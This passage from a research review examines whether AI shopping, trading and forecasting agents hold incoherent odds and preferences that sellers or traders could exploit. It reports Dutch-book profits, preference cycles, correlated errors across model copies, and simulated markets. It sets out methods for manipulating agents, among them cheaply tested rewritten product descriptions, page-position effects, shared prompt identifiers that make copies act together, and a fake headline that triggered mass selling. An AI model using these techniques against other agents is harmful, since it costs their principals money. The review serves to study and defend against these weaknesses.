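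This sensitivity could hurt a trader, because two principals who phrase their requests differently may have agents with different odds, and the trader couldn't rely on odds recorded from one when dealing with the other. It could also help a trader who can slip a cheerful remark into a negotiation, since the remark might make the agent easier to exploit.

Useful information didn't always help either. A table showing how many of the 60 returns fell in each range made the forecasts more coherent, as one would expect if miscounting was part of the problem. But the forecasts became much less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar told the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgment. Giving the model the company's name also made them less coherent, and adding a news headline about the company reduced coherence further.

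Asking about all 14 events in a single question almost removed the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about each event together with its opposite also helped, but pairing more loosely related events made the answers worse. So GPT-OSS-120B can give coherent forecasts when the related events are in the same question. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask for forecasts this way, but a program that posted odds on a whole set of events could easily do so.

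The bettor can make more profit when events depend on each other in more ways. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two companies' shares moving together to the questions about each company, the profit rose by 0.0024 on average. Extra questions can never reduce the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. The more closely linked sets still had higher profits, by about 0.001 for two companies and 0.002 for two days.

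All the experiments on wording, grouping and repetition used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which answered 345,500 of the 365,100 questions in the study. Andrews and Sarkar chose it partly because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. Other models might give less repeatable answers, or remain incoherent even when shown all the events together. The forecasts also covered only share returns, and nobody could trade on them. Andrews and Sarkar present the profits as a measure of incoherence, and don't claim that anyone could have earned them.

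### Do models' preferences run in circles?

The dean's job candidate lost money because his preferences formed a cycle. Most tests have found few such cycles in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They sampled groups of three outcomes and looked for cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these groups. For the largest models the rate was below 1%, and more capable models generally had fewer cycles.

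Even a low rate can leave many cycles. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million groups of three, so if one group in a thousand formed a cycle, there would be more than 20,000 cycles. But few would be useful to a trader, because a trader has no way to deliver most of these outcomes.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested a choice closer to a purchase. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a level of risk, and had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. The share of three-way comparisons that were transitive ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for four models, including GPT-4o.

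Both studies presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers. This is a sensible way to find a model's underlying preference, but it hides a sensitivity to order that a seller who controls the menu could exploit. When the two options were the same portfolio, several models almost always picked the same letter. This habit does no harm when the options are identical, but it could decide a choice between two options that are nearly equally good.

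Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also affected the choice between the original two. The effect was small for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a change of about 17% in the odds of choosing one over the other, but for Gemma 4 it was equivalent to a fifteenfold change. A seller who could make an agent switch portfolios by listing a bad third option, and switch back by removing it, could charge for both swaps. But the models' rankings stayed fairly stable even when the strength of their preferences changed, so this would work only when the agent was almost indifferent between the two options. Such an agent would pay very little for each swap, so the seller would need many swaps to make much money.

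Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, treated order effects as failures. They tested models against the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem:

- **Completeness.** They asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders. A changed answer counted as a violation, and so did a refusal to compare the options.
- **Transitivity.** They asked about all three pairs in a group of three options and looked for cycles.
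- **Continuity.** They offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10. As the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, the model should have switched to the gamble once and not switched back.
- **Independence.** They combined each of two options with the same third prize, at the same odds, and checked whether the model's choice between them reversed.

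Models that reasoned in writing before answering passed more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements of rationality. This conclusion seems to conflict with the high transitivity scores in the portfolio study, which used only models without reasoning. The two studies treated order differently, which probably explains part of the conflict.

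A model could also pass the continuity and independence tests without having stable preferences of its own. The prompts told it to maximize its monetary gain, so it could pass by calculating averages correctly. Someone who gives a shopping agent a clear goal might get similar benefits from reasoning. But if the instruction is vague, the agent has to fill in the preferences itself, and there's less evidence that it would do so consistently.

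Tak and colleagues also asked models for the most they would pay for goods such as a new ceramic mug, and for the least they would accept to sell one. People usually ask for more than they would pay, but all the tested models did the opposite on average. This could expose an agent to a money pump. In a hypothetical case, if an agent would buy a mug for $12 and sell it for $9, a trader could sell it the mug, buy the mug back and keep $3. However, the models may have quoted a typical shop price and a typical resale price. They also included small models such as Qwen3-4B, so the result may not hold for the models behind commercial agents.

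*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) is the closest match to human experiments on preference cycles. It tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in people. In one set, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. Someone who ignored small differences in the chance of winning would choose the larger prize between any two neighbouring gambles. But they might choose the better chance between the first gamble and the last, which would complete a cycle.

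Across 60,000 trials, Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11 instances, all in model versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions. This doesn't show that the models are more coherent than people, because although the gambles were the same as in the human experiments, the models made each choice in isolation and answered with a single token (a word or part of a word), whereas people remember their earlier choices. None of these studies had a model both choose between two bets and put a price on each, so their results can't be compared with human rates of preference reversal.

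### When an option improves

Models may produce few cycles among unrelated outcomes because most of those outcomes are easy to rank. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made the test harder by using small improvements. They took statements from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and had an AI model write three worse and three better versions of each, much as a $40 prize could have versions from $10 to $70. They checked the results and kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

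If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. If it instead chooses B over the improved A, its preferences form a cycle, because it also prefers the improved A to the original. Ajayi and colleagues tested for this by counting how often a model chose each version of a statement over a given alternative. A model passed the test for that statement and alternative if improving the statement never made the model choose it less often.

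Models passed 59.5% of the time on average. The lowest rate was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict the next word, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The failures weren't due to confusion about which version was better. Models chose the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two versions of the same statement directly.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
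|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of these six models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, which counts against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale. This evidence isn't decisive, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

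The pass rate is a crude measure. One different answer out of 20 can turn a pass into a failure, so a model could fail often while mostly getting the order right. A model can also pass if its choices don't respond to the improvements at all, because its rate of choosing the statement then never falls. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed very little as the statements improved, which may explain part of its high score.

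Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually made the same choice almost every time they saw a given pair, so at least some of the contradictions involve firm choices rather than near-ties. A trader would gain little from an agent that was nearly indifferent, but one with firm preferences that ran in a circle might pay more for each swap. It is unknown whether shopping agents have such preferences about the goods they buy. Even within this experiment, the pass rate for models without reasoning varied by subject, from 38% for statements about personal freedom to 68% for those about life and species, so we can't infer from these figures how an agent would choose between hotel rooms.

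### Choosing an outcome without working for it

A model might choose one outcome over another in a test without that preference affecting anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes for each of seven models based on the model's own choices. The rankings were coherent enough to predict 94% of the choices set aside for checking. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks, presented as competitions, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

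A panel of other AI models compared the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised. Entries written for an outcome that the model had ranked highly beat those written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Entries written after a strong appeal for effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time, so the models that wrote them could do better work when asked.

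These results cast doubt on the idea that models have goals they will work towards, but they matter less for whether models can be exploited. An agent can lose money just by accepting swaps, even if it would never work harder when promised the thing it chose.

### Why testing a model costs less than testing people

Ajayi and colleagues asked each model 4,200 questions per ladder, or about 420,000 for all 100 ladders. If a question cost a tenth of a cent, the whole test would cost $420 per model. The largest commercial models cost more than this, and Andrews and Sarkar asked 14 of their 15 models each question only once to limit the expense. But a trader may need far fewer questions to find one exploitable set of odds. The 14 questions about a stock-day would cost 1.4 cents at the same price, and the worked case used only three of the answers.

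Experiments on people are slower and more expensive than experiments on models. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien gave each subject $7 to start with, which would pay for 7,000 questions to a model. People also change during testing. Chu and Chu's subjects became consistent after a round or two of losses, so nobody could have kept repeating the same trade to study it or profit from it. A model that starts every session afresh won't learn from earlier sessions that it is being tested.

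*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that just asking people what they believe can influence what they do next. The study avoids this problem with models by asking for a probability and a decision in separate sessions. A tester can likewise change one word of a question and ask it again in a new session without the first answer affecting the second.

Coherence can also be tested before the forecast events happen. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about share returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found average arbitrage profits of between 0.007 and 0.008. The forecasts therefore contradict each other, though it will take up to a decade to find out how accurate they are.

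Developers and sellers can both use these advantages, but a seller's private tests will be useful only if the agents it later meets give the same answers as the copy it tested.

### From a test result to a trade

A bettor can collect an arbitrage profit from a model's answers only if an agent accepts bets or purchases based on them, and the agent's decisions might not match those answers. Yamin and colleagues propose a way to check for a mismatch. They give a model a description of a patient, ask for the probability that the patient has a disease, and separately ask for a diagnosis. If, among patients given the same probability, the model diagnoses the disease more often in those who really have it, it must have used information that the probability left out. A rational agent couldn't hold that probability as its true belief and still make those decisions, and a trader who relied on the stated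 probability might offer a bet that the agent would turn down.

The software around a model can also remove a flaw. Many of the preference tests allowed only a single letter as an answer, while a deployed agent may reason at length or look up prices. The software could add flaws too, for example by giving the model irrelevant text.

An agent that trades on incoherent odds may still avoid exploitation if other people set the prices. Suppose an agent holds the three probabilities from the worked case and can trade at market prices of 0.41 and 0.39 for the narrow ranges and 0.80 for the wide one. It thinks both narrow tickets are overpriced and the wide one is underpriced, so it sells one of each narrow ticket for a total of 0.80 and buys one wide ticket for 0.80. The payouts cancel out whatever happens, and the agent loses only trading fees. A counterparty could take more only by getting the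 agent to trade at prices close to its own probabilities.

An agent that posts its own prices is more exposed, but it can protect itself with a margin. If it sold each ticket for one cent more than its stated probability and bought each for one cent less, the bettor in the worked case would pay 41 and 39.33 cents for the narrow tickets and receive 80.67 cents for the wide one. The bettor's guaranteed gain on a set of three $1 tickets would fall from 3.34 cents to 0.34 cents, and a margin of 1.2 cents would eliminate it.

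An agent is safe from a Dutch book if its margin on every ticket is at least as large as the arbitrage profit per unit staked. A margin of one cent on a $1 ticket would have protected GPT-OSS-120B on all but about six of the 100 stock-days, without making its forecasts more coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 would have needed a margin of about 20 cents on average, and few customers would accept such prices.

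## Measurements of whether copies and related models fail together

Researchers have mostly measured how often agents give wrong answers to the same questions, which is easier than testing whether copies of a model share the same incoherence. Such correlated errors are different from incoherence, since ten copies can all quote the same wrong odds while those odds remain consistent with one another. Ten copies could also each be incoherent in a different way, so a trader would need a different set of bets to exploit each one. Correlated errors still matter because whatever causes them, such as the same training or the same prompt, could also make copies share an incoherence.

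### The effective number of independent agents

Suppose that N agents answer the same questions, and we write 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The error correlation ρ describes how closely two agents' lists match. It is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions, and 0 if one agent's mistakes give no clue to the other's. If all the agents have the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation, the share of agents that are wrong varies from question to question as much as it would among a smaller number of independent agents:

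N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of ρ = 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4, independent agents. Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.47 here.

### Copies in a prediction market

The correlation of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer to choose from. In the main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, started with $100 each and traded on 50 questions. A copy bet only when its confidence in an answer was higher than the market price. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%, and a market of 40 copies did no better either.

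Copies of the same model erred together even when they answered alone, without the influence that traders watching the same price might have on each other. Across four small models, the average correlation between copies was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average between different models was 0.40, so ten agents that each used a different model would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

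The choice of questions probably raised all these figures, since every model faces the same tempting wrong answers in TruthfulQA. People share misconceptions too, and the study had no human forecasters for comparison, so the figure of 1.4 alone doesn't show that copies are more alike than people.

The study attributes much of the correlation to preference training, in which a developer trains a model to favour the better of two answers. To test this, it compared versions of a model from just before and just after that step:

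| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton version of Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Correlation rises most in the Princeton model, but that model was close to guessing before preference training, and random guesses don't correlate. The Tulu results are better evidence. They show that preference training makes copies of one model more predictable, perhaps because each copy becomes more likely to give the model's most common answer. The comparison covered only copies of the same model, so it doesn't show that preference training makes different developers' models more alike.

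### Different models, same wrong answers

A trader needs to know whether two agents will be wrong in the same direction, not only whether both will be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both missed a multiple-choice question. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who miss a question probably also tend to choose those.

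More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that this agreement rises from about 60% to 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company or basic design added seven or eight points, and higher accuracy added about five. Models from different companies can also be very similar. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

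Kim and colleagues found similar agreement in a task closer to a real decision. They simulated a labour market in which up to 20 firms used randomly chosen models to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would have left out only 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the agreement may not all have been error. But an applicant undervalued by one model couldn't count on another firm's model to correct the mistake.

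Trading decisions show a similar link between ability and agreement. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 invented market situations. They estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared the models on the part of their trading that this gap didn't explain. More capable models were more alike in this unexplained part, and sharing a provider made no detectable difference. The evidence is limited because seven models make only 21 pairs, and every model appears in six of them.

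Ross and colleagues also calculated how much of the unexplained trading would cancel out in a large group. Its variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for the group average, however many models took part. By the formula above, even a very large group of these models would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

### Markets where every agent makes the same mistake

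Agreement isn't always harmful. In a simulated market for one share, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one model. The copies saw a signal of the share's true value, and the more copies there were, the more closely the price followed that value.

The researchers then showed every copy eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. When every trader was a copy, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. With neutral commentary, all three models tested had traded in the right direction every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 now did so only 42% of the time.

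This experiment shows that a shared mistake doesn't average out, but it doesn't show that better models cause more damage. Showing that would require comparing groups of equally informed agents that differed only in how alike they were. Every agent read the same commentary, which might have misled quite different models all at once too.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three models, and each sold its whole holding after reading a single fake headline. When 400 agents in a simulated market behaved the same way, the price crashed in every run. An attacker who had bet on a fall could have made a large profit, though through deception rather than a money pump.

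### How copies come to differ

Copies of a model can behave differently because their principals give them different instructions, software and tasks. Even copies with the same input can give different answers, because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation between copies from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from 71% to 62%. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making them less accurate, but the ten were still equivalent to only about two independent forecasters.

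Small details of the input can affect whether copies of a model act independently or in unison. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, made four separate calls to one model. Each copy decided, without communicating with the others, whether to take part in a task, and the group did best if about a third took part. Each prompt included an identifier, a long random string with no bearing on the decision.

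The agents chose nearly independently when each had its own identifier. When all four shared one, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups chose unanimously, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. These models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it was low enough, so the same number led to the same choice. Identical prompts alone weren't enough to cause this. With no identifier, GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance.

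The effect also depended on the model and the label. Groups using GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, were unanimous only 33% of the time when they shared an identifier. When Ezaki and colleagues labelled the string as a record's identifier instead of the agent's own, unanimity among the GPT-6 Sol groups fell to 59%. That is still well above chance, so a seller who put the same order number in offers to many agents might be able to get them to make the same choice.

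Copies can therefore look independent in ordinary use and still share a rule that makes them act together when their inputs match. In a related paper, *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) argue that trading agents that interpret market data in similar ways may disagree in normal times but come to agree under stress. Their argument is theoretical, and they haven't measured how large the effect would be.

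User instructions may account for more of the variation in agents' results than sampling does. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, and people earned more if their agents got better deals. Although everyone had the same goal, the agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated for themselves. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation, and better models made little difference.

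Anthropic found almost the opposite in Project Deal, where the model affected results and aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices, which were about $26 above other sellers' on average. An asking price is also an instruction, so the two studies may agree more than they seem to. Agents may respond to definite instructions, such as a starting price, but change little when told to be tough. This fits the tests in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), where rewriting one agent's appeal changed the text but left the outcomes equivalent, though the study tried only one kind of rewrite.

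The software around a model is another source of difference. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested four designs of trading agent on several models for two months, using live prices and simulated portfolios. Some designs kept a memory of past trades, and others divided the work among analyst, trader and risk manager roles. The paper concludes that changing the design affected results more than changing the model. The model still mattered, since one design gained 40.8% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 and only 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. These results could also owe a lot to luck, because the test covered only two months of trading in two stocks and two cryptocurrencies.

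These results count against treating copies of a model as uniform targets. A trader usually can't see another principal's prompt or software, so a flaw found in the bare model is useful to the trader only if it persists across most of the ways people set that model up. A flaw that remains after a change of tone may still disappear when the agent has a price limit or a record of past trades.

### What correlation is worth to a trader

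Suppose each of 10,000 copies misprices 30% of the goods that a trader could offer. If the trader picks an item at random, about 3,000 copies will misprice it on average, whatever the correlation. But a trader can test one copy first and offer only an item that the copy mispriced. The chance that another copy makes the same mistake is then

0.30 + ρ × 0.70

If the test copy misprices an item, the expected share of other copies that also misprice it is 30% with no correlation and about 78% with a correlation of 0.68. At 78%, the trader can expect about 7,800 victims among 10,000 copies. If the test copy prices the item correctly, only about 1,000 others will misprice it, and the trader can try something else. Traders therefore gain more from searching before they trade when copies' errors are correlated. In the earlier break-even example, 95% of copies shared the flaw, and the trader recovered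 the search cost in about five hours. With a share of 78%, this would take about six hours.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a similar conclusion about attackers in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, using a theoretical model with illustrative numbers. Agents built on the same AI model become an attractive target when the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents but the cost of the attack does not. That cost might grow if a trader had to adapt the attack to each principal's prompt.

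Differences between copies don't always protect their principals. Suppose one agent prices a $1 ticket on an event at 51 cents and another prices it at 45 cents. A trader can buy the ticket from the second, sell it to the first, and keep 6 cents whatever happens. Each agent's odds may be coherent, but together they are certain to lose money. A firm that ran both agents would be incoherent as a whole. Making their prices agree would remove this loss, even if both prices were wrong.

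### What it changes for the developer

A widely shared flaw is easier to notice, at least for someone who sees many purchases. Suppose a flaw adds 50 cents to the price of each purchase, and the price of the same item normally varies with a standard deviation of $5. A principal who makes 20 purchases can't tell the flaw from bad luck, because the average of 20 prices typically varies by more than a dollar. A developer that sees one purchase from each of 10,000 copies could spot it, because the average of 10,000 prices typically varies by only about 5 cents. If only 3% of the copies had the flaw, the average loss would be 1.5 cents, and the developer would probably miss it too.

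This advantage depends on ordinary price changes being independent. If prices had a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because many shops raise them before Christmas, the formula would reduce the 10,000 purchases to about 99 independent ones. The average would then vary by about 50 cents, enough to hide the flaw. The developer could avoid this problem by comparing its agents' purchases with those that other agents made in the same week. But a developer that sells only the model may never see the purchases, and the shop or payment company that sees them may have no reason to check them.

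Once a developer finds a shared flaw, one patch can remove it from every copy that receives the update. Copies that people downloaded and run themselves keep the flaw until their owners replace them. If the cause is a shared identifier in the prompt, whoever wrote the surrounding software can fix it by giving each agent its own identifier. If models from several companies share the flaw, each company must patch its own models, while the trader moves on to those not yet patched.

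Updates can also spread new flaws. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a shock that hits every agent on a shared model at once. Preference training made the Tulu models more accurate but also made copies more likely to err together. A developer that used more preference training to repair an agent might end up with fewer flaws, each shared by more copies.

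## Simulated markets in which sellers and other agents take advantage of AI buyers

A shop can profit from an agent's preferences without understanding them, by rearranging its products, watching what agents buy and keeping whichever arrangement earns the most. Researchers have studied this in simulated markets, where they control everything the agent sees. Agents in these markets often choose badly, but only some of their losses come from incoherence. Others come from serving the principal poorly, such as by bargaining weakly or giving away a budget, which a coherent agent could also do.

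### Where a product stands on the page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they took eight listings from Amazon and displayed them in two rows of four. They showed an agent a picture of the page and asked it to choose something good for a typical person. The agent then put one item in its basket.

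The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each kind of product. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. The products in the top row were therefore no better on average than those in the bottom row.

They then fitted a standard formula to the choices. Each product i has a score Uᵢ, which depends on its features and position, and the agent chooses it with probability

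P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. If one product's score is 1 higher than another's, the agent chooses it about 2.7 times as often. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top added 1.22 to a product's score. With eight identical products on the page, it would choose from the top row 77% of the time. It would pick the second product in that row 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner only 4.5% of the time.

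All three models that the researchers studied most closely preferred the top row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first, Claude the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. The formula also gives the price increase that would cancel out each advantage, leaving a product's sales unchanged:

| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
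|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row to top row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

The larger figures are extrapolations, because Allouah and colleagues kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market.

Most of these responses could be coherent. Ratings and reviews carry information about quality, and an agent that trusts a shop's recommendation may be right to pay more for a product labeled "Overall Pick", even though the label meant nothing in this experiment. The agents also distrusted advertising. A "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

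The influence of position on the agents' choices is harder to defend. Telling them to ignore position made little difference, which counts against the idea that they might treat it as a clue to quality because real shops often put better products first. The effect also remained when they received a plain text list instead of a picture, so trouble reading the picture can't be the cause.

Suppose that two phone covers are equally good. One costs $15 and is in Claude's favourite position, and the other costs $10 and is in the bottom right corner. According to the fitted formula, Claude would choose the $15 cover about three times in four. If the shop then swapped the covers' positions and prices, Claude would usually choose the other cover, again for $15. No ranking of the two covers by quality and price fits both choices. An agent that makes both choices spends $30 instead of $20, so the money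 pump index for the two purchases is 10/30, or 33%. That is far above the roughly 6% that Echenique and colleagues found for American households, but those households faced ordinary supermarket prices, while the shop in this example set its prices to exploit the agent.

The shop only has to put the expensive cover in the good position, without buying anything back or charging for a swap. The incoherence is much easier to exploit this way than through the dean's contracts, because the agent loses money through ordinary purchases.

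### Missing the cheapest item

Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with one right answer. In one, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought a more expensive product over 63% of the time and GPT-4o did so about 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 still failed in about 9% of cases where one item was slightly cheaper. In another test, one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time.

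Paying more for an identical product is incoherent for an agent that cares about saving money and nothing else on the page. But missing a 1% discount 63% of the time costs an average of only 63 cents on a $100 purchase, and agents missed the discount much less often when it was 10%. The position effect is more serious because, if the fitted formula is right, it can outweigh much larger price differences.

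*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* reports similar results from another web shop, where prices, ratings and psychological nudges shifted agents' choices substantially and predictably. The agents were strongly biased even though they lack the cognitive limits that researchers usually blame for such biases in people. Tiredness and limited attention may explain why a person takes the first item on a page, but being free of those limits evidently isn't enough to make a chooser consistent.

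Neither result shows that agents are easier to exploit than people. Human shoppers also favour products near the top of a page, and Allouah and colleagues didn't run their experiment on people. They found that the agents responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do in other studies.

### Sellers who rewrite their descriptions

Sellers usually can't choose where their products appear, but they can change the descriptions. Allouah and colleagues first recorded how often an agent bought each product in 200 visits. They then gave another AI model one product's listing and every product's sales share, and asked it to write a more appealing description without inventing features. Finally, they reran the same 200 visits with the new description, so that only the wording differed.

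The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. The new description had no statistically significant effect in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and product category, but in the other six the gain ranged from 9 points to nearly 24. The phone cover was the only category in which the effect was significant for two of the models, so a description that increases purchases by one model may not increase purchases by another.

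The sales figures don't show whether the principals lost anything. If the new description mentioned a useful feature that the old one left out, the agent was right to respond to it. If it only repeated the same facts in more flattering language, the agent's choice depended on wording that did not affect what the principal would receive. That would be the kind of incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found when irrelevant remarks changed a model's odds.

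The experiment does show that a seller can find such an advantage at little cost. Suppose each visit costs one cent, so testing a description with 400 visits costs $4. If agents buy 10,000 mousepads a month and a new description wins the seller 5.6% of those sales at a profit of $2 each, the seller earns an extra $1,120 a month. Even if three out of four descriptions fail, testing all four costs only $16. According to the University of Illinois' *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, sellers can run such tests without access to the model, by changing the text it retrieves and recording its recommendations.

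Such a seller would learn from its sales records which description sells better, and could exploit a buyer's inconsistency without understanding it. Lichtenstein, by contrast, had to know that her student's prices contradicted his choices before she could lead him through a cycle of trades.

### When an update changes the agent's taste

Developers sometimes change these habits without meaning to. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and its purchases shifted substantially from some products to others. A seller who had paid for a place in the bottom row would have lost sales.

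The update stops a seller's old method from working, but the new version was still sensitive to position. A seller could have rerun the test, moved to the top row and continued to take advantage of the AI buyer. When retesting costs a few dollars, frequent updates are at most a nuisance to sellers.

The way products are presented still influences later models' choices. In a poster for a later version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A product's position still affected whether the agents bought it, though the effect differed between models. The agents were still less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed, and rewriting a product's description could still greatly increase its market share.

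### Taking the first offer

In the mock shop, the agent dealt with a page that could not reply. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) put agents on both sides of a simulated market with invented customers and businesses. Assistant agents acted for customers who wanted, for example, a Mexican restaurant that served empanadas and had free parking. Service agents acted for the businesses. Both kinds of agent could search for one another, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. At the start, the customer's agent didn't know which businesses could meet the request or what they charged, and the businesses' agents didn't know the customer's budget.

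The best models got customers close to the best possible outcome when search worked perfectly, but their results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times more of an advantage from responding quickly than from offering better quality.

Accepting the first proposal may be incoherence or poor service, depending on when the agent decides. An agent that accepts the first adequate proposal before the others arrive is like the agent that buys the first bike under its limit. It may be coherent, but it serves its principal badly. If the agent has all the proposals in front of it and still takes the first, the order of arrival affects its choice as position on a page would, and no ranking of the restaurants fits its choices.

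Competition wouldn't necessarily correct this. If every restaurant learned to reply within a second, tiny delays would decide whose reply came first, and no restaurant would have a lasting advantage. The restaurants would stop profiting from the habit, but, as with Laibson and Yariv's competing traders, the customers' agents would choose no better than before.

### A platform and sellers that learn by trial and error

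Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping platform and its sellers as both adapted to an AI buyer. Collusion normally means that rival firms coordinate to keep prices high, and it is tacit when they do so without an explicit agreement. In Affonso's vertical version, the platform and its sellers never communicate, but each profits from the same weaknesses in the buyer.

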